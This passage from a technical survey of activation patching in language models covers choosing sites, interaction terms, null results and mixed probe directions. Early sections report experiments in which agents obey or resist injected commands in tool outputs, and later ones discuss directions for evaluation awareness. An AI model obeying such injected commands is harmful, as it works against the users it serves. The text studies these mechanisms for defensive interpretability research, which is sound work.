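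Yu and colleagues describe this as a gap between readability and actionability. A likely reason for the gap is that the information that decides the tool had not yet reached the final token at layers 8 to 16, since replacing the whole activation there also switched no choices. The null result is therefore evidence about the patching site more than about the role direction.

The switch between layers 16 and 18 may also be less abrupt than the flip rate suggests, because a choice changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. With six tools to choose from, patching the whole activation switched 25.6% of choices at layer 16, 68.2% at layer 18 and 95.4% at layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift in the two-tool task rose from 2.3 at layer 14 to 14.3 at layer 16.

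Yu and colleagues caution against concluding from the table that source role determines which tool the model picks. In every pair, the donor and recipient are both user instructions but call for different tools, so source role cannot explain why the unedited model picks the weather tool for one and the calculator for the other. Yet their projections onto the role direction must differ, because a projection shift of zero would leave the activation unchanged. By layer 18, then, the projection also reflects something related to the tool. The experiment therefore shows only that the model's choice is sensitive to changes along this direction.

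They also swapped whole activations between pairs of simulated agent runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task and type of tool output, but the model obeyed an injected command in one and resisted it in the other. At layer 20, patching an activation from an obedient run into resistant ones raised the attack success rate to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. The reverse patch lowered the rate among obedient runs to 15.2%. These pairs test prompt injection more directly, but patching whole activations doesn't isolate role here either.

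### What an edit at the final token leaves out

Patching only the final token leaves the earlier tokens' activations unchanged, and attention in later layers can still bring information from them to the final token. Suppose a patch after layer 20 raises the projection at the final token from 2 to 7. If attention to earlier tokens lowers it by 2 in each of layers 21 and 22, the projection is only 3 after layer 22. The patch would then have little effect even if the model uses the projection.

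Yu and colleagues found signs of this problem in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks over several tool calls and some tool outputs contain malicious commands. For the direction, they used the difference of means between runs in which the attack had succeeded and runs in which it had failed. They then used the one-sided edit described earlier to lower any projection above the harmless average. This was not a projection patch, because it had no donor. They applied the edit at different tokens in the same 96 runs.

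| Token edited | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B (layer 20) | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B (layer 22) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Final token before the model acts | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected command | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

Editing the injected command worked at least as well as editing the final token, though the advantage was only three runs out of 96 in each model. Both positions are therefore good places to edit here.

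The single edit worked poorly when it was made at a later layer and the agent had already taken several steps. For the 40 Qwen runs at their first step, the attack succeeded 22.5% of the time with the edit at layer 20 and 25.0% with it at layer 24. For the 44 runs at their third step or later, the rates were 38.6% and 84.1%. Over all 96 runs, moving the single edit from layer 20 to layer 24 raised the attack's success rate from 31.3% to 54.2%. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 lowered it to 32.3%, and editing at both layers 20 and 22 gave 27.1%.

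The result for the whole tool output suggests that layers after 24 still use those tokens, which an edit at the final token leaves unchanged. This can't be the full explanation, because an edit at layer 20 leaves the same tokens unchanged, and they receive even more attention after layer 20 than after layer 24. Yu and colleagues found that attention to the text around the tool output increased between the two layers, but they don't claim to have identified the cause. They also compared these sites on the same runs, so the most effective sites may have done better partly by chance.

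### One edit or an edit at every generated token

The projection patch described so far edits the last prompt token's activation once, while the model processes the prompt. This can affect the rest of the reply by changing the first generated token, which the model takes as input for the next step. The layers above the edit also compute new keys and values for the last prompt token. Attention uses these vectors to pass information to later tokens, and the model normally stores them for the rest of the reply. (If the software recomputes the whole prompt at every step, the experimenter has to reapply the edit to the same prompt token each time.) But each generated token has its own unedited activation, which draws again on all the unedited prompt tokens.

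An edit made at the last prompt token after the last layer can affect the reply only through its first token, because no attention remains to pass the edit on. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether an edit of this kind could push small models to decline questions that they would otherwise confabulate on (answer confidently but wrongly). Refusals by Qwen3-1.7B nearly always start with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei used a probe to find a direction that separates upcoming refusals from wrong answers, then added a multiple of it once, at that position.

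On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, an addition about 0.9 times the length of the activation made 29 replies start with a typical refusal word, but only 9 were refusals. Asked who directed *Emilia Pérez*, the unedited model named Luis Llosa. The edited model started with "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong. On 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, an addition twice as large made every reply start like a refusal, but 53% still gave the correct answer.

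Kazei also forced the reply to start with "As" without editing the activation. This turned 11 of the 30 wrong answers into refusals, about as many as the edit had. So the edit set the opening word, and ordinary generation from that word produced the refusal. The samples are small, and the model labelled its own replies as refusals or not, although a second model agreed with 85% of its labels on a sample of edited replies.

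Gemma 2 2B showed a similar gap when Kazei edited it partway through the network, where the edited activation could also affect later tokens. Adding a vector up to the length of the activation turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Adding one about six times as long as the activation raised this to 87%, but the result of such a large edit is harder to interpret.

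Patching the last prompt token may not affect every part of an answer that spans several tokens. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied agents that write commands to move files. Patching the last prompt token changed only the probability of the first word, "mv". The file name depended on activations at the command's own tokens, which accounted for 73% of the patching effect in Qwen3-8B and 70% in Qwen3.5-9B. Measuring only the first token would therefore miss most of the choice between commands.

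The experimenter can instead repeat the edit at every generated token. This tests what the model writes while the projection is held at a new value, whereas a single edit tests whether a change at the end of the prompt is enough to alter the reply. If only the repeated edit changes the reply, the model may be restoring the original value from the prompt at each step, or the repeated edit may work only because it disturbs the activations much more.

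A repeated projection patch can't keep copying donor values once the donor's and recipient's replies use different words, because their tokens no longer correspond. The experimenter then needs a fixed target, such as the average projection over replies in the donor condition. Steering by addition doesn't have this problem. If an earlier edit has already raised the projection at a later token, a patch adds only the remaining difference from the target, while steering adds its full amount again.

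### Selecting the site

Probe accuracy is a poor predictor of where patching will change a model's behaviour. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) tested projection patching along probe directions on multiple-choice questions. At the end of the list of options, a probe could detect information about the correct option, but patching along the probe direction there barely affected the answer. The effect rose sharply only at the final token before the answer.

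*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a more extreme case in the last 12 tokens of an agent's reasoning. A readout from these activations predicted how decisively the model favoured one action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. But adding a direction associated with an action produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing several directions at once with the donor's values never succeeded, and replacing all 12 activations produced the donor's action in 20.8% of pairs.

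The experimenter therefore has to find a site by patching, and may select one that scored well by chance. Suppose a sweep covers 28 layers and 5 token positions, with 20 prompt pairs and a true flip rate of 10% at all 140 sites. If the sites' results were independent, the chance that at least one showed a flip rate of 30% or more would be about 80%. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

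*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) illustrates the difference between searching for an effective site and testing one chosen in advance. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas had Llama 3.1 8B solve maths word problems step by step, then patched activations from the written reasoning into a run that had to answer directly. In a pilot on 64 questions, they tried patching into every token of the direct-answer prompt, and the final token consistently gave the largest effect. The main experiment kept that position fixed and varied the donor token and the layer. For 99.5% of questions, at least one patch led to the correct answer, but individual patches succeeded on average only 19.6% of the time in early layers, 31.4% in middle layers and 30.0% in late ones. The best single combination of donor position and layer worked for up to 80% of questions. The 99.5%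 figure shows that useful information existed somewhere in the reasoning, which was their question, but it would greatly overstate the effect of any site chosen in advance.

A sound procedure separates the search from the test:

1. Divide the prompt pairs into three sets, one to estimate directions, one to choose the site and one for the final test. Keep rewordings of the same content in the same set.
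2. Choose a few tokens that have a counterpart in every prompt, such as the last token of the phrase that differs and the final prompt token.
3. On the selection set, patch the whole activation at these tokens across the layers and record the logit difference. This shows where the activation matters at all, and the logit difference picks up effects that are too small to change the model's choice.
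4. Estimate the direction separately at each promising site and repeat the sweep with projection patches. If several neighbouring layers work about equally well, prefer an early one, because later activations are more likely to contain the answer itself.
5. Fix the site, the direction and the target value, then run the patch once on the test set. Report that result as the effect, and publish the sweep alongside it.

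*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) followed much the same plan with full-state patches in three small open-weight models. The experimenters used 128 calibration questions to scan eight layers at three token positions, including the number that stated the score penalty for help and the final prompt token. They fixed one layer for each of these two positions, then tested both layer-position pairs on 512 questions from a different dataset. They corrected for 72 tests and required a significant effect with each prompt as the donor.

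The model's architecture can rule out some sites before the sweep starts. In one of the three models, Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. From layer 23 onwards, later computation uses only the last token's activations, so patching an earlier token there cannot affect the answer.

A site that works for one kind of prompt may be a poor choice for another. When Yu and colleagues made one-sided edits on Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 24 worked best on short synthetic prompts, but on the agent runs a single edit at that layer did much worse than one at layer 20. The prompts used to choose the site should therefore resemble those in the final test, including in their length and the number of steps the model has already taken.

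## What a change in behaviour, or its absence, establishes

Suppose a projection patch makes a model switch from "Rome" to "Paris". The claim that the model uses this direction to choose its answer then depends on five premises:

1. The patch moved the behaviour towards the donor's.
2. The new value of the projection caused the change, and an equally large disturbance in another direction would not have had the same effect.
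3. On unedited prompts, the projection differs between the two conditions in the same way as it does in the patch.
4. The later layers treat the patched activation as they treat activations from ordinary prompts.
5. The direction v represents the feature that the experimenter names it after.

If all five premises hold, the direction carries part of the effect that switching the condition has on the behaviour, at this layer and token. The experiment does not establish anything stronger, because other directions, tokens or layers may carry the rest of the effect or duplicate this part, and the result may not extend to prompts unlike those tested. If a premise fails, the experiment usually still supports a weaker claim.

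| Premise that fails | Claim that survives |
|---|---|
| 1. Change in behaviour | This patch had no detectable effect on this measure at this site. |
| 2. Projection, not disturbance | The output is sensitive to disturbances at this site. |
| 3. Natural difference | The projection can change the output, but it doesn't explain why the model answers the two conditions differently. |
| 4. Normal processing | A route from the direction to the output exists, though ordinary prompts may never use it. |
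| 5. Right name | The direction carries part of the condition's effect, but what it represents is unknown. |

The second premise is easy to overlook when the measure is a logit difference. Suppose the recipient's is −5 and the donor's is 5. A patch that merely destroys information might bring the recipient's to 0, which looks like moving it halfway to the donor's. An experiment with only two possible answers has the same weakness, because any disturbance will flip some answers. When Yan's patches made Llama-3-8B give the donor's exact sum, chance was a much less plausible explanation because there were hundreds of possible sums.

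The third premise needs checking whenever the experimenter sets the target value by hand. It can also fail with paired donors. Suppose the projection rises from recipient to donor in half of the pairs and falls in the other half. Each patch may still change the behaviour, because the direction may represent a detail that happens to differ within each pair, but the direction can't then be what distinguishes the two conditions. Plotting the projections of both conditions on unedited prompts would reveal this.

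In the tool-choice experiment of Yu and colleagues, the fifth premise is the doubtful one, because every prompt was an instruction. The fourth and fifth premises each need separate experiments, which later sections describe.

### Patching in both directions

Suppose the donor prompt produces some behaviour and the recipient prompt does not. Inserting the donor's projection into the recipient run tests whether that value is sufficient for the behaviour. Replacing the donor's projection with the recipient's in the donor run tests whether the donor's value is necessary. Unlike projection removal, this replacement uses a value that the model produced on a comparable prompt.

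An intervention shows that a value is "sufficient" or "necessary" only given the rest of the run. Inserting a value may change the output from "Rome" to "Paris" when the prompt is about a landmark's location, but the same value would probably not produce "Paris" in a prompt about cookery. Likewise, if removing the value abolishes the behaviour, then the behaviour depended on that value in this donor run, but other prompts might produce the same behaviour without it.

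When the behaviour is a choice between two answers, each patch tests both sufficiency and necessity. Patching the calculator prompt's projection into the weather prompt replaces the weather value with the calculator value. If the model switches tools, then given everything else in the weather prompt, the calculator value was sufficient for choosing the calculator and the weather value was necessary for choosing the weather tool. The reverse patch tests the same two values in the calculator prompt and may give a different result.

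### Four runs and an interaction term

The disagreement between insertion and removal is measurable. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies it using mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that bypasses it. The mediators in the paper are whole transformer components, such as attention heads.

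They measured components, so applying their result to a direction is an extension. The mediator becomes the projection at one site, and the bypass becomes the rest of the activation at that site and the activations at all other positions. The algebra still applies because it uses only the outputs of four runs, but their measurements may not hold for directions.

Let Y be the output measure, such as the logit difference. Its first subscript shows which prompt the model runs on, and its second shows which prompt supplies the projection.

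| Run | Prompt | Projection | Made-up logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_RR | Recipient | Recipient's | −4 |
| Y_RD | Recipient | Donor's | 1 |
| Y_DR | Donor | Recipient's | 3 |
| Y_DD | Donor | Donor's | 6 |

The total effect of switching the prompt is Y_DD − Y_RR, which is 10 here. Three further differences divide it up:

- The insertion effect is Y_RD − Y_RR = 5. In mediation analysis this is the pure indirect effect.
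- The removal effect is Y_DD − Y_DR = 3. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the natural indirect effect, although Pearl, who introduced that name, used it for the insertion effect.
- The pure direct effect is Y_DR − Y_RR = 7, the result of switching everything except the projection.

Subtracting the insertion effect from the removal effect gives the interaction term:

INT = Y_DD − Y_DR − Y_RD + Y_RR = 6 − 3 − 1 − 4 = −2.

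So the removal effect equals the insertion effect plus INT. The total effect is the removal effect plus the pure direct effect, because Y_DR cancels when the two are added. Substituting for the removal effect gives

total effect = insertion effect + pure direct effect + INT = 5 + 7 − 2 = 10.

The interaction term measures how much the projection's effect depends on the rest of the run. It is negative here, so the projection has a smaller effect when the rest of the run comes from the donor.

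Outputs of 0 and 1 show the extreme cases. Let 1 mean that the model behaves as it does on the donor prompt.

| What produces the donor's behaviour | Y_RR | Y_RD | Y_DR | Y_DD | Insertion effect | Removal effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's projection OR donor's bypass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Donor's projection AND donor's bypass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Donor's projection alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

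In the OR arrangement, inserting the donor's value changes the output, but removing it does not, because the bypass is enough to maintain the behaviour. In the AND arrangement, removing the value changes the output because the behaviour needs both components, but inserting it does not because the recipient run lacks the other one. An experimenter who tests only insertion or only removal would miss the projection's role in one of these two cases.

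A flip rate can show an interaction even when the logits have none. Suppose the donor's projection always adds 2 to the logit difference and the donor's bypass always adds 3. If the logit difference starts at −4, the four runs give −4, −2, −1 and 1. Only the last is positive, so the model's choices follow the AND pattern. If it starts at −1, the runs give −1, 1, 2 and 4, and the choices follow the OR pattern. INT computed from the logits is 0 in both cases. The decomposition is therefore safer to compute from logit differences, with flip rates reported separately.

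In logits, an interaction comes from the nonlinear steps after the edit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the mediator between the two conditions, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. For a projection patch, δ_M would be the projection shift times v. If the later layers are linear over that region, H̄ is zero and so is the interaction. It is also small when the two prompts produce nearly the same activations, which is another reason to use closely matched pairs.

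They measured how much this matters for components by ranking attention heads by insertion effect and by removal effect, then computing the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. One task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to", which the model should complete with the name that appears only once. In another, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number greater than 32.

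| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

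Two heads show why the rankings diverge. On 1,000 indirect-object pairs in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, which copies the correct name to the output, had the largest insertion effect of all 144 heads (2.58) but a removal effect of only 0.29. Head 5 in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name, had an insertion effect of 0.02 and a removal effect of 1.08. The other prompt in each pair contained no repeated name, so inserting this head's output there gave the later heads little usable information.

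The sign of INT alone doesn't identify how components are connected, because INT summarizes a component's dependence on the whole rest of the model. Four backup heads in the same task resemble the name-copying heads and have negative interaction terms, as duplicates of those heads would. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the name-copying heads, the removal effects of three of the four backup heads changed by at most 0.02. Duplication by the name-copying heads alone therefore doesn't explain why the effects of these three heads overlap with the rest of the model.

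### Stating the size of an effect

A shift of 5 in the logit difference is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. There are two natural comparisons. Let Y_full be the output when the recipient run receives the donor's whole activation at the same site, and suppose it is 4 in the example above. Then

share of the full-state effect = (Y_RD − Y_RR) / (Y_full − Y_RR) = 5/8 = 62.5%,

share of the total effect = (Y_RD − Y_RR) / (Y_DD − Y_RR) = 5/10 = 50%.

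The effect of patching a direction can be compared with the effect of patching the full state at the same site, or with the effect of changing the whole prompt. A high share of the full-state effect can still be a small effect if patching the full state does little. In the tool-choice experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, patching the role direction at layer 12 produced 50% of the full-state effect (0.11 out of 0.22), but neither patch changed any choice.

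The complementary patch can be used to calculate the effect of removing the direction within the site. At layer 20 of the same experiment, inserting the role direction produces 81% of the whole-activation patch's effect. Restoring only the recipient's projection after a whole-activation patch gives the complementary patch, so the removal effect would be 41.05 − 6.81 = 34.24, or 83%. The two shares nearly agree, so the direction and the rest of that activation contribute almost additively, at least on average.

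The effects of separate patches don't always add up. In GPT-2 small, 26 of the 144 attention heads make up the known circuit for the indirect-object task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other 118 heads with those from the other prompt, and the logit difference fell by 1.44. When they had already replaced the circuit's outputs, replacing those of the other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.08. The contribution of these 118 heads changed sign depending on the state of the rest of the model, so a single share would describe it badly. Anyone reporting a share should specify which prompt the patched run used.

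Over many pairs, dividing the average patch effect by the average total effect is better than averaging the shares, because a pair with a small total effect can distort the average share. Suppose one pair has a total effect of 10 and a patch effect of 5, and another has 0.1 and 0.5. The shares are 50% and 500%, which average 275%, but the ratio of the average effects is 2.75/5.05, or 54%. Shares above 100% also have other causes, which a later section examines. The spread between pairs is also worth reporting. For 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit, the standard deviation of the insertion effect across prompts was larger than the size of its mean.

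### How much of a prompt's effect one direction can carry

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared a single shared shift with more flexible edits. They showed models the same texts or images under two prompts, for example "Are there people in this image?" and "How many people are in this image?". At the last prompt token, they fitted five kinds of map from the activations under the first prompt to those under the second:

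1. a translation, which adds the same vector to every activation;
2. a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling, plus a translation;
3. the same, but with separate scaling for each axis;
4. an affine map, which can mix the dimensions in any linear way;
5. a nonlinear map, for which they used a small neural network.

They then ran the model with the first prompt on texts or images not used for fitting, and replaced the activation at one layer with the mapped version. For comparison, they used full-state patching with the actual activation from the second prompt.

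The best-fitting translation is the difference between the two conditions' means. Adding it to each recipient's activation is the same as raising the activation's projection onto the difference-of-means direction by the difference between the conditions' mean projections. The comparison therefore directly tests how far a fixed shift along one direction can reproduce the effect of a new prompt.

Across three language models and three vision-language models, all open-weight and with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, the translation explained more of the change in activations than any later step added. It also changed behaviour considerably, but each more flexible map brought the replies closer to those from the reference patch. A translation moves all activations by the same amount, so it can't regroup them. If a prompt asking about topic places career stories near one another, they stay close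 together after the translation, even when the new prompt asks about emotion. The affine map was the first to come close to the new prompt's grouping, and the nonlinear map added less than the affine map had.

In the example replies from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a translation at layer 22 shifted the activation from the question of whether there were people to the question of how many there were. It changed "yes" to plausible counts, such as "five" and "four". When the first prompt was instead "What is the capital of France?", the translation changed "Paris" to "two" whatever the image showed. With the rotation and scaling added, the replies varied with the image and agreed with the reference patch on five of seven images. The translation seems to have transferred the task of counting, but the count itself depended on other parts of the activation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, even the task did not transfer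 reliably. In all five printed examples, the model still answered that there were people in the image after the translation at layer 27, while the affine map produced a number.

So one direction can account for most of the measured change in activations but only part of the change in behaviour. The share of variance it explains cannot replace the shares in the previous section. The behavioural scores are fairly coarse, since they come from automatic keyword matching on replies of up to 50 tokens.

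### What a null result leaves open

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a null result for a direction that a model appears to represent clearly. They asked models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, some set in worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 of these questions, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered, with 99% accuracy, the answer that the stated evidence supports, but the model's own answers were right only 50% of the time.

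In one experiment, researchers estimated a direction from the differences between each question and its reverse ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?"), using only questions that agree with common sense. They then tested the model on questions that contradict common sense, setting the projection at layer 27 to the average for commonsense questions. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 51.2%, but a control direction estimated from nonsense questions gave the same result. Accuracy was 48.7% when they set the projection two standard deviations above the commonsense average.

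This doesn't show that the model ignores the direction. The direction was meant to distinguish a question from its reverse, and it hardly distinguishes the two kinds of question the patch compared. The projection averaged 26.25 on commonsense questions and 24.09 on the others, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The third premise was therefore already weak before the patch was applied. With 80 questions, the margin of error was also about 11 percentage points either way, and Ding and Zhang treat changes below about 10 points as unresolved.

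Another of their experiments tested the contrast that the direction came from. They removed the projection from both members of 30 commonsense pairs, each made up of a question and its reverse, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's predictions for the two. The divergence fell by 96%, compared with a change of less than 1% for a random direction. This is evidence that the direction matters to this contrast, but setting the projection to 0 moves it six or seven standard deviations below its usual value, which puts the fourth premise in doubt.

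They also tried larger edits at the same layer on the 42 questions the model had answered wrongly, using commonsense questions it had answered correctly as donors.

| Edit | Answers that became correct |
|---|---|
| Donor's whole activation | 24 of 42 |
| Whole activation from a random other question | 13 of 42 |
| Average difference between donors and recipients, added to each recipient | 8 of 42 |
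| The question's own activation | 0 of 42 |

Layer 27 is this model's last layer, so patching the whole activation there should make the model repeat the donor's answer. There were only two possible answers and all the recipients' answers were wrong, so the 24 successes in the first row are probably the questions whose donor had the opposite answer. Ding and Zhang instead conclude from this row that the whole activation carries enough information to correct more than half of the answers.

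Adding the average difference did worse than inserting a random question's activation, so its 8 successes are not evidence that the direction has a special role. They do not rule out such a role either, because replacing a whole activation is a much larger disturbance. A random vector of the same length as the average difference would be a fairer control.

A null result has at least five explanations besides the model not using the feature. Further experiments can test each one.

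| Explanation | Further experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong site | Patch the whole activation at the same site | This has little effect either |
| Too small a shift | Set the projection to higher percentiles of the donor condition | An effect appears within the natural range |
| Feature spread over several dimensions | Patch several orthonormal directions together | The effect grows as directions are added |
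| Redundant copies | Patch several sites together | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones |
| Compensation by later components | Hold later components at their outputs from the unedited run | The effect appears once they can't respond |

The whole-activation patch is a good first test. If it works and the projection patch does not, the site matters but the direction or the size of the shift is wrong. If neither works, as at layers 8 to 16 in the tool-choice experiment, the result is weak evidence about the direction. The site may still hold one of several copies of the feature, and removing that copy would have no effect because later layers can read the feature from another token.

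Redundancy can hide sizeable effects. On the later-year task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled two early MLPs in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with averages. Disabling the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and disabling the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each made up for part of the other's absence. (They call this excess a cross-interaction. It is positive when two components overlap, whereas INT is negative in the OR arrangement.)

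Some components have little effect until others are disabled. On the indirect-object task, one backup head had a removal effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the experimenters had disabled the name-copying heads. Another changed from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Patching either head alone would have misled the experimenters about what it can do. Patching a direction could mislead in the same way if later components restore what the patch removed.

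What a null result means also depends on which patch produced it. A failed insertion is compatible with an AND arrangement, in which the donor's value only has an effect together with something the recipient run lacks. A failed removal is compatible with an OR arrangement, in which something else can produce the behaviour without the removed value. If both patches fail and the measure is a logit difference, neither arrangement explains the result on its own, and the remaining possible explanations are the site, the direction and the size of the shift.

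A null result is most useful when it comes with an upper limit on the effect. If a patch flips none of 100 independent pairs, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 pairs, the limit is about 14%. The data then support the claim that a shift of this size, at this site and on prompts like these, changes the model's choice less often than the limit.

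## Whether the effect belongs to the feature the direction is named after

Experimenters name a direction after the labels they used to estimate it, but the direction may also capture other features. If v points partly along truth and partly along plausibility, patching along it changes both, so a switched answer doesn't show which one the model used. The claim that v represents the feature it is named after therefore needs separate tests.

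### How a direction comes to mix features

Suppose the first entry of an activation represents whether a piece of text is an instruction, the second represents how polite it is, and only politeness affects the model's answer. In the prompts used to estimate the direction, instructions were also more polite than other text, so the estimate is v = (0.6, 0.8). The experimenter patches between two prompts that differ only in the first entry, with the recipient at (0, 0) and the donor at (10, 0). The projection shift is 6, and the patched activation is (3.6, 4.8). The patch transfers about a third of the difference between the prompts and adds 4.8 to politeness, even though the prompts were equally polite. The added politeness changes the answer, but the experimenter wrongly attributes the change to the instruction feature.

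Closely matching donors and recipients can't correct a direction that mixes features, because the mixing happens when the experimenter estimates v. Both a difference of means and a probe can pick up anything that varies with the label in the estimation prompts, as with language and currency in the shop example.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording of the prompts affects a difference of means. The feature was evaluation awareness, a model's representation of whether someone is testing it. Noël wrote six introductory texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and followed every text with the same tasks. For example, one evaluation text described a trial watched by human supervisors, and one ordinary-use text described an agent halfway through a job for a user. Because the tasks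 were the same, any differences among the 36 directions, one from each pair, had to come from the introductory texts.

The tests covered ten open-weight models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two directions from the same pair of texts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For two directions from different pairs of texts it was 0.37, so a shift of 10 along one changes the projection onto the other by only 3.7. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the texts, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation text and 31.5% to the ordinary-use text. Two experimenters who both patch "evaluation awareness" could therefore be making largely different edits.

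Adding more tasks would hardly have changed these directions, because a single task already recovered a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99. Averaging over several wordings should help more, since it keeps what the directions have in common while the rest partly cancels. (In another team's prompts, where the items themselves varied in wording, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14, so the number of items can matter too.)

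Noël did not patch along any of these directions, so the study doesn't show how much their effects on behaviour would differ. It does show that a high readout score is weak support for a direction's name. The usual test set contrasts multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated them with a score of 0.993, where guessing gives 0.5. Noël also randomly swapped the labels within each pair of an earlier study's prompts, which should remove any information about evaluation. Directions built from the swapped labels still scored 70% to 116% of the values that the earlier study had published for the real directions.

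### When a probe relies on quiet directions

A probe can also go wrong without any confound in the prompts. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes, which predict a number such as a year of birth. They describe the activations by their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on component i is then

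w_i = cov_i / (σ_i² + λ/n),

where cov_i is the covariance between that coordinate and the target in the sample, σ_i² is the variance of the coordinate, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares. A positive λ gives ridge regression, the most common form of regularisation.

With no penalty, a component with very little variance can get a large weight. For a target with variance 1 and 8,000 examples, a component that the model uses might have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8 with the target, which gives it a weight of 0.2. A component that the model doesn't use might have a variance of 0.0001. Its covariance with the target should be zero, but chance typically makes it about 0.01/√8000 = 0.00011, and dividing by 0.0001 gives a weight of 1.1. The probe's direction is then about 80 degrees away from the component that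 the model uses. A penalty of λ = 10,000 adds λ/n = 1.25 to each variance, which reduces the two weights to 0.15 and 0.00009. A real activation can have thousands of these low-variance components.

To test this on Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues used prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" about people born between 1900 and 1999, so the next digit gives the decade. They estimated directions for birth year at layer 8, on the last token of the name, and then made ordinary projection patches from one person to another. If the recipient was born in the 1920s and the donor in the 1980s, a perfect patch would move the model's average prediction to the 1980s. The reference direction came from DAS, which has the advantage of training on the effect of the patch itself, as a later section examines.

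| Direction | Squared error when reading the year (standardised) | Variance of activations along it | Squared error after patching (decades) | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 0.021 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 3.83 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 8.28 | 6.4 | 0° |

Patching along the direction that best predicted the year left the squared error at 13.7, the same as without a patch. The ridge direction roughly halved the squared error, reducing the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.7. It is much better for patching, but it still carries only part of what determines the answer.

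The least-squares direction fails partly because patching it shifts the activations very little. Activations vary about 13 times less along that direction than along the ridge direction, so donor and recipient projections hardly differ. The direction could in principle matter at larger shifts, but when Emneby and colleagues trained DAS on combinations of the 100 components that the least-squares probe weighted most, they found no direction among them with a real effect.

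As the penalty λ rose, the error after patching fell to a minimum and then rose again. With an extremely large λ, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a label with two classes, this is the difference-of-means direction, so increasing the penalty gradually moves a regression probe from one standard estimate to the other. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the effect of the patch. They chose it on the same data they used to report their results, but from only about a dozen candidates, so the results probably overstate the ridge direction's performance only slightly.

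Testing on new examples would have exposed the problem with the least-squares probe in Llama. On held-out people, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. The same test would have missed the problem in a small transformer that was not trained further and was probed for its running estimate of a hidden state. The least-squares probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on new examples there, yet patching along its direction still had almost no effect.

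These results cover one language model and probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes in interpretability are logistic classifiers. Tiwari and colleagues found a related instability in a logistic truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Its training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every regularisation strength they tried, but only about 4 of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unregularised probe stayed in the top 30 at the strongest setting. They didn't compare how these versions of the probe affected behaviour, and they used a different method to estimate the direction in their main experiments.

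A direction can predict a label significantly better than chance even if removing it has no effect on the behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares three models' probe directions for capitulation, or giving in. Removing the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 at predicting the label changed nothing, although the 0.632 score was significantly better than chance. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold score above which removal has an effect.

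### Which parts of a truth direction affect the answer

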